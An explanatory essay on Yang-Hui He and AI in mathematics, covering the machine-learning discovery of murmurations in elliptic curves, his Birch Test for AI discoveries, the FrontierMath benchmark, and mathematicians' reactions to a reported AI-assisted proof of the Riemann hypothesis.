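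The classification worked almost at once with a_p values as input. The team took curves from the LMFDB, an online database, and described each by a long list of its a_p values. They used logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, which multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and picks the most likely rank. Trained on samples of 20,000 curves per rank, it distinguished rank 0 from rank 1 with a precision of 0.961, and rank 1 from rank 2 with a precision of 0.999.

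Nobody knew why it worked so well. Lee asked an undergraduate, Alexey Pozdnyakov, to find out. The LMFDB sorts curves by conductor, a whole number built from the primes at which the curve behaves badly, which serves as a measure of complexity. Pozdnyakov took roughly 10,000 curves with conductors between 7,500 and 10,000, separated them by rank, and averaged a_p over each group, one prime at a time. In symbols, for rank r and conductors from N₁ to N₂, he plotted

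f_r(p) = (1/n) × (sum of a_p(E) over all n curves E of rank r with conductor between N₁ and N₂).

The averages formed two clear waves, one for each rank.

He, Lee and colleagues show the effect in a smaller set of curves, with conductors from 200 to 400. At p = 13 the average a_p is 0.77 for curves of even rank and −2.26 for curves of odd rank, as the usual rule predicts. At p = 53 the signs have swapped, with averages of −1.48 and 1.51, and by p = 97 they have swapped back. For a single curve of rank 1, the running total of a_p usually stays negative, so number theorists did not expect the average over many such curves to rise above zero. The waves also keep their shape if one doubles the conductors and stretches the scale of primes to match. The peaks fall in the same places, even though the two sets have no curves in common.

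Oliver said the picture looked like "that thing that birds do", Lee looked up the word for flocking starlings, and He suggested the title *Murmurations of Elliptic Curves*. They posted the paper in April 2022, half expecting to hear that the pattern was well known. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, an editor of the LMFDB, checked it on over a billion curves. He wrote to the number theorists Peter Sarnak and Michael Rubinstein to ask for an explanation, but neither knew of one.

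Machine learning prompted the question through the classifier's success, and one program, principal component analysis, had in a sense already found the answer. It looks for the weighted sum of the inputs that varies most from curve to curve. When the team applied it to lists of 564 values of a_p, the resulting weights followed the same wave, although the program received no information about rank. Oliver told Quanta Magazine that the team recognised this only later. Yang-Hui He and colleagues report that more sophisticated tools also detect the waves, but mostly pick up quantities that number theorists already knew.

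The discovery also depended on luck. The waves would have vanished if the database had sorted the curves differently. Specialists also usually rescale a_p so that its size doesn't grow with p, but Pozdnyakov, who was inexperienced, hadn't. Oliver doubts they would have found the pattern without him. Experts at a workshop on murmurations remarked that Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer could have spotted it in their data in the 1950s. Yang-Hui He and his coauthors call the discovery the work of an "AI-human hybrid", which seems fair, and He doesn't count it as automatic.

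They go too far when they suggest that the same classifier would likely have uncovered the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture if nobody had made it. The experiment works only if somebody first thinks of comparing the rank with solution counts, and that was most of Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer's idea. Yang-Hui He's own attempt in 2019 didn't use that comparison, and it failed.

Murmurations are still his best reply to the complaint that machine learning gives predictions without explanations. The final statement describes an average that anyone can compute without a neural network, and mathematicians can try to prove things about it.

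### What has been proved

Cowan (2023) offered an early heuristic explanation, without proof, in *Murmurations and Explicit Formulas*. Number theorists combine all the a_p of a curve into a single function, its L-function, and an "explicit formula" relates the a_p to the points where that function is zero. Each zero contributes a wave, and because the zeros in a family of curves are spaced fairly regularly, the waves reinforce one another instead of cancelling.

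The first major theorem came in October 2023 from Nina Zubrilina, then Sarnak's doctoral student at Princeton. She proved an exact formula for the shape of murmurations in modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions with their own L-functions. Other groups have since proved similar results for other kinds of modular form and for Dirichlet characters, which are simpler objects from the study of primes. So murmurations, which were first seen in elliptic curves, are a general phenomenon.

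The murmurations of elliptic curves themselves have been harder to explain. Each curve corresponds to a modular form, but these forms are only a thin subset of those in Zubrilina's theorem, so an average over all of them gives little information about the subset. In *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024), Cowan wrote that there were still no theorems, conjectures or even heuristic predictions for the original experiment. His earlier argument explained why there should be waves but did not predict their exact shape.

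Most progress since then has come from sorting curves by height, which measures the size of a and b, instead of by conductor. Cowan derived a formula for this case using the conjectures in his title, which are unproven predictions about averages of L-functions. In *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* (2025), Sawin and Sutherland conjectured the shape of the waves. With this ordering, the waves are no longer visible in the plain average. As *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (2026) explains, one first has to average each curve's a_p over a range of primes, and then average over the curves.

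The pattern Pozdnyakov plotted, with curves sorted by conductor, remains unproved. Sawin and Sutherland call the prospects for even a partial result "grim", because number theorists have proved almost no statistical results for curves in that order. They still make a prediction for curves with prime conductor, and *BSD Invariants and Murmurations of Elliptic Curves* (2026) compares it with data. He, Lee, Oliver, Pozdnyakov and Sutherland are preparing a longer paper on murmurations in L-functions generally.

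## What He says about AI mathematicians, and who disagrees

He expects AI to do most of the proving in mathematics one day, and he is mostly looking forward to it. He uses the term "AI mathematician" for a system that finds problems, conjectures and proofs, with or without human help. At the end of his 2025 essay *Mathematics*, He imagines a distant future in which such systems settle every major conjecture and propose the next ones. Human mathematicians would then "become priests to oracles" and explain the results to everyone else. He compares them to philosophers, who have spent centuries on Plato.

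### Three ways AI can help

He (2024), in *A Triumvirate of AI Driven Theoretical Discovery*, sorts mathematical work into three kinds and thinks AI can help with each.

"Bottom-up" mathematics starts from axioms and derives everything else by logic. AI can help by writing and checking proofs in a language like Lean. In 2025 He thought the main obstacle was a shortage of examples, since people had written only millions of lines of Lean and a reliable language model typically needs billions to learn from. He hoped for software that would translate ordinary papers into Lean. After that, he wrote, AI finding proofs of major open problems might no longer be a fantasy.

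"Top-down" mathematics starts from examples and hunches, and it is what he has done with neural networks since 2017. He thinks outsiders overlook it. A policy maker at an AI safety conference joked to him that mathematicians were high on the list of jobs AI would take, and he decided she was picturing someone who derives theorems from definitions all day. Real mathematicians, he replies, play with examples until something sensible comes out, then write it up in the opposite order. Gauss, for instance, guessed at sixteen from tables how quickly the prime numbers thin out. (He says the proof took some 50 years. It took just over 100.)

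"Meta-mathematics" treats the whole literature as text. In 2018 He, Vishnu Jejjala and Brent Nelson fed the titles of physics papers to a simple program that turns each word into a list of numbers, based on the words around it. Adding the lists for "string theory" and "Calabi-Yau" gave about the same result as adding those for "M-theory" and "G2". This makes sense because G2 spaces play the same role in M-theory, an eleven-dimensional relative of string theory, as Calabi–Yau manifolds play in string theory. Modern language models go much further. He told Scientific American that a colleague had a very technical question about the monster group, a huge and famous symmetry group, and that a language model led them to the answer, a theorem buried in an old treatise.

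### The Birch Test

Yang-Hui He, Kevin Buzzard and others at a six-month workshop in Cambridge in 2023 wanted a stricter standard than the Turing test, which a machine passes by being mistaken for a person in conversation. They named their test after Bryan Birch, whose talk had inspired it. He and Mikhail Burtsev, a colleague at the London Institute, published the test, which has three conditions, in *Nature* in January 2024.

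He requires a discovery to be automatic, meaning that AI makes it without human intervention, but the strictness of his wording varies. In his 2025 essay, people may not choose the data, the literature or the algorithm. In his January 2026 slides, AI need only generate the discovery. Almost nothing could meet the stricter version, since somebody usually picks the data.

The result must be interpretable, meaning a precise statement that a mathematician could not distinguish from a colleague's. His own 2017 network fails this requirement because it outputs a number and no formula.

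The discovery must also be non-trivial enough for human experts to work on it. In 2024 He judged that several AI discoveries failed the test, either because people had readily proved them or because they hadn't influenced their field much. As AI gets better at proofs, it will often prove its own conjectures before human experts can work on them, so a system could fail the test because it is too good at proofs.

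The slides score the four closest candidates.

| Discovery | His verdict, January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Relations between properties of knots (DeepMind) | Fails non-trivial |
| Murmurations | Fails automatic |
| Singularities in fluid equations (DeepMind) | Fails automatic |
| Erdős problems 124 and 481 (Aristotle, by the company Harmonic) | Passes automatic and interpretable, almost passes non-trivial |

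His verdict on the knot result seems too generous. DeepMind's researchers described their method as "guiding human intuition with AI", so by his standards it should also fail the automatic condition. Aristotle came closest, solving its two problems with "zero intervention". He does not give it full marks because it produced no conjecture of its own, as the mathematician Paul Erdős had already posed the problems.

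### The weekend in Berkeley

When Scientific American asked He why he was so sure that AI would soon solve important open problems, he pointed to FrontierMath, a set of difficult unpublished problems that the non-profit Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. In May 2025 Epoch invited thirty mathematicians, including He, to Berkeley to finish FrontierMath's fourth and hardest tier, whose problems would take experts weeks to solve.

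According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, the researchers worked for two days in groups of six, competing to write problems that they could solve and OpenAI's o4-mini could not. They signed non-disclosure agreements and communicated only through the messaging app Signal, in case a language model scanned ordinary email and learned the answers. Each problem that o4-mini could not solve earned its author $7,500. Yang-Hui He received $1,500 for one, according to the Financial Times' *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?* (2025), so he may have shared a prize.

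The group found ten such problems, but with difficulty. Ken Ono, a number theorist who helped lead the meeting, watched o4-mini solve a PhD-level problem in about ten minutes, after it had tried a simpler version for practice. Its search of the literature, which turned up obscure but critical papers, struck He most. In 2022, he recalled, ChatGPT couldn't find the tenth digit of 7 divided by 13. He now compared the AI to a very good graduate student. He also worried that people would trust it too much because it stated everything so confidently, which he called "proof by intimidation".

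In July 2025 the best score on the fourth tier was 6.3%, again by o4-mini, as Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. That is three problems out of 48. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later raised the record to 13%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no model had yet solved, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！* (2026). The early scores were low partly because Epoch had paid for problems that o4-mini got wrong. Even if each problem has now been solved by at least one model, a single model may not be able to solve them all in one run.

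The main criticism of FrontierMath is about its funding. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, as Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) notes. Epoch did not disclose the funding at first, and apologised in January 2025. Critics suspected that OpenAI's models had seen some of the problems. OpenAI's access is a good reason to discount its scores a little, but it can't explain the whole trend. Google had no such access, yet its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think comes within one problem of GPT-5 Pro's record in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

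Epoch's newer test has no secret answers. Burnham writes in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* that it consists of 68 Erdős problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026.

### "Where is our place?"

He sounded much less cheerful in September 2025, on a panel at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, where prizewinners meet young researchers. Harris (2025) reports in *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?* that He marvelled that generative AI was doing mathematics so well "without any understanding of mathematics", and asked, "Where is our place?" Asked in the Scientific American interview, published in August 2026, whether the prospect of an AI breakthrough worried him, he said, "Not at all." He said he didn't need to prove the theorems himself and just wanted to know the answers.

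This is only weak evidence that he changed his mind. The interview was translated from a German magazine, and in it he counts eight years since 2017 and treats a breakthrough as still to come, so he probably gave it months before August, perhaps not long after Heidelberg. He was also answering a different question, and a person can be unsure what mathematicians will do all day and still want to see the proofs. He expressed both views on one panel in Heidelberg, saying that he really wanted to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and that if mathematicians had to become priests to oracles to get it, so be it.

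### The Riemann hypothesis

Yang-Hui He got his wish sooner than he expected. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the zeta function equals zero only at inputs whose real part is one half, apart from some known exceptions. The positions of these zeros control how evenly the primes are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof "working with Claude", the company's AI, as Yates (2026) reported in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community soon confirmed it. Yang-Hui He does not appear to have commented on it publicly.

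It wasn't the first such result that year. De Toffoli and Duede list the others in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*: in May AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős, in September OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem (about the equations of fluid flow), and in October it released hundreds more solutions.

He was right that language models would produce new mathematics, but he expected it to take much longer than it did. In 2024 he wrote that they should do so once they had a database of all contemporary mathematics, which was "certainly many decades in the future". They did it in about two years, without the database. By November 2025 he was bolder, writing that AI was "not too far" from solving open problems. But in June 2026, *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* (Burtsev, He and colleagues, 2026) still called the overall state of the art limited.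 One of its five authors works at Google DeepMind, so this was partly an insider's assessment.

They also predicted that progress would come from teams of specialised AI agents rather than one all-purpose AI mathematician. An October test by First Proof (2026), a project that gives AI systems unpublished research problems, offers mild support. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven of ten problems with no human input, and a more elaborate system built on Astra solved nine.

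The most accurate forecast so far is that people and AI would work together. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) reports that Alpöge guided Claude's approach until, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

That help is also one reason the proof doesn't pass the Birch Test, since the discovery was not automatic. But even a proof with no human help would fall short on He's scoring. He and his colleagues designed the test mainly for conjectures, because He thinks finding the right question is the vital part of research. A proof of an old conjecture answers a question a person has already found, which is why Aristotle only "almost" passed. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would fall short for the same reason, even though the problem is far more important than Erdős problem 124.

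### Answers before understanding

Peter Sarnak, the Princeton number theorist who took an early interest in murmurations, won't yet call the hypothesis proved. He told Xinhua, in *Acclaimed mathematician stresses human understanding of math in AI era* (2026), that it has only been "verified". He thinks a statement becomes a theorem when people can "understand it and explain it and put it in a lecture". De Toffoli and Duede go further and define a proof as something that gives people insight.

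He could take a good reply from his own 2024 article. Mathematicians have long accepted the four-colour theorem, whose proof needs a brute-force computation, and the classification of finite simple groups, whose details would take longer than a lifetime to read. Neither result would count as a theorem if one person had to understand the whole proof. Sarnak could answer that people understand the plan of both proofs, and that nobody could say the same of the 17 million lines in November.

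Part of this disagreement is about the word "proved". A more useful question is how much it helps to know that the Riemann hypothesis is true without knowing why. Yang Jie of *China Youth Daily* notes in *AI证明了黎曼猜想，丘成桐等数学家如何回应* (2026) that more than a thousand mathematical statements assumed the hypothesis. They no longer need the assumption, whether or not anyone understands why it is true. But the answer surprised few people. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said he had believed the hypothesis the day before the news and still believed it. He wanted to understand why it is true, because that could give mathematicians new ways to study primes.

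He would probably agree with much of this. The priests' whole job is to interpret results, and his test requires the statement, though not its proof, to be interpretable. He differs from Sarnak mainly in being happy to have the answer first.

It is unclear how long they will have to wait. The original proof would fill over 250,000 pages if written out for people, according to Long Yun's report in *Science and Technology Daily*, *数学进入了一个新纪元* (2026). Maynard hoped that AI could compress it and that a readable version would follow within a few years. The compression has already started. A 76,000-line version appeared five days after the first, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). At the same number of lines per page as the 250,000-page estimate, it would fill about 1,100 pages.

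Sarnak also fears that if only companies have the machines, companies will decide what the theorems are. Mathematicians would then be "priests to oracles" that companies own. This worry is harder for He to answer. Price is not yet the problem, since a run of GPT-6 Astra on all ten problems in First Proof's October test cost $36. But the one system built on a model that anyone can download solved none of the problems.

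### Great problems and great questions

Shing-Tung Yau, He's co-author on the seven-spheres paper, has changed his position more visibly than He has. In June 2026 Yau told the Chinese broadcaster CGTN that AI could solve many "nice, cute questions" but was far from great mathematics (*Shing-Tung Yau*, 2026).

By early November Yau was calling AI a tsunami. His essay *丘成桐：关于AI与数学的思考* (2026) describes OpenAI's work on one of his own conjectures, which predicted how the total size of the places where a vibrating surface or space stays still grows with the frequency. OpenAI's AI proved the upper limit for smooth surfaces and found counterexamples in three dimensions and above. Yau also suggested, as an extreme example, that someone who used AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis might deserve a doctorate even if they contributed little and did not fully understand the proof. Alpöge announced his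 proof less than three weeks later.

Yau then declared that mathematics had entered a new era. Yau told Xinhua, in *Shing-Tung Yau* (2026), that he was "not at all worried" about AI replacing people. His remaining objection is that AI solves important problems but doesn't pose them, and that it has made no conceptual leap like Descartes's coordinates or the imaginary numbers. Burtsev, He and colleagues had made nearly the same claim in June, writing that AI lacks "taste" and that people still make the decisive creative leaps.

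Yau's new claim can be tested, though he could be accused of changing his standard, since in June he had doubted that AI could solve great problems at all. AI would refute the new claim by inventing a concept that mathematicians adopted. It is too early to be confident either way about the Riemann proof, because nobody has read enough of it to know what ideas it contains.

Yau's argument that the limit is permanent is weaker. Yau reasons that AI's power must level off because it draws on human knowledge, which is finite. But human mathematicians also learn from a finite stock of earlier work, and they keep finding new things. AI can also generate its own training material. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program mentioned in Yang-Hui He's 2025 essay, learned Go by playing against itself.

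### Who sets the pace

Maia Fraser, a mathematician at the University of Ottawa, sat on the Heidelberg panel with He and praised what AI could do. But she was concerned about speed, and said some changes might happen by default before anyone had asked whether people wanted them. Nobody can un-invent AI, she said, but "we do have agency". He's willingness to become a priest doesn't address her concern, because the bargain he would accept would also bind colleagues who never agreed to it.

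A year later, many more mathematicians shared her concern. In September 2026, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society wrote to its president asking for the declaration of an AI "emergency". Luckhurst (2026) reports in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* that another 500 mathematicians then endorsed the letter, which expressed extreme concern about the pace of AI and what it means for both mathematics and humanity.

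He has stayed out of that larger argument. In the 2025 essay he leaves the question of AI's influence on civilisation to AI researchers, sociologists and philosophers. The *Nature* article of June 2026 urges scientists to "lean in" and to build the new systems "with care and ambition", but takes no position on regulation, or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.
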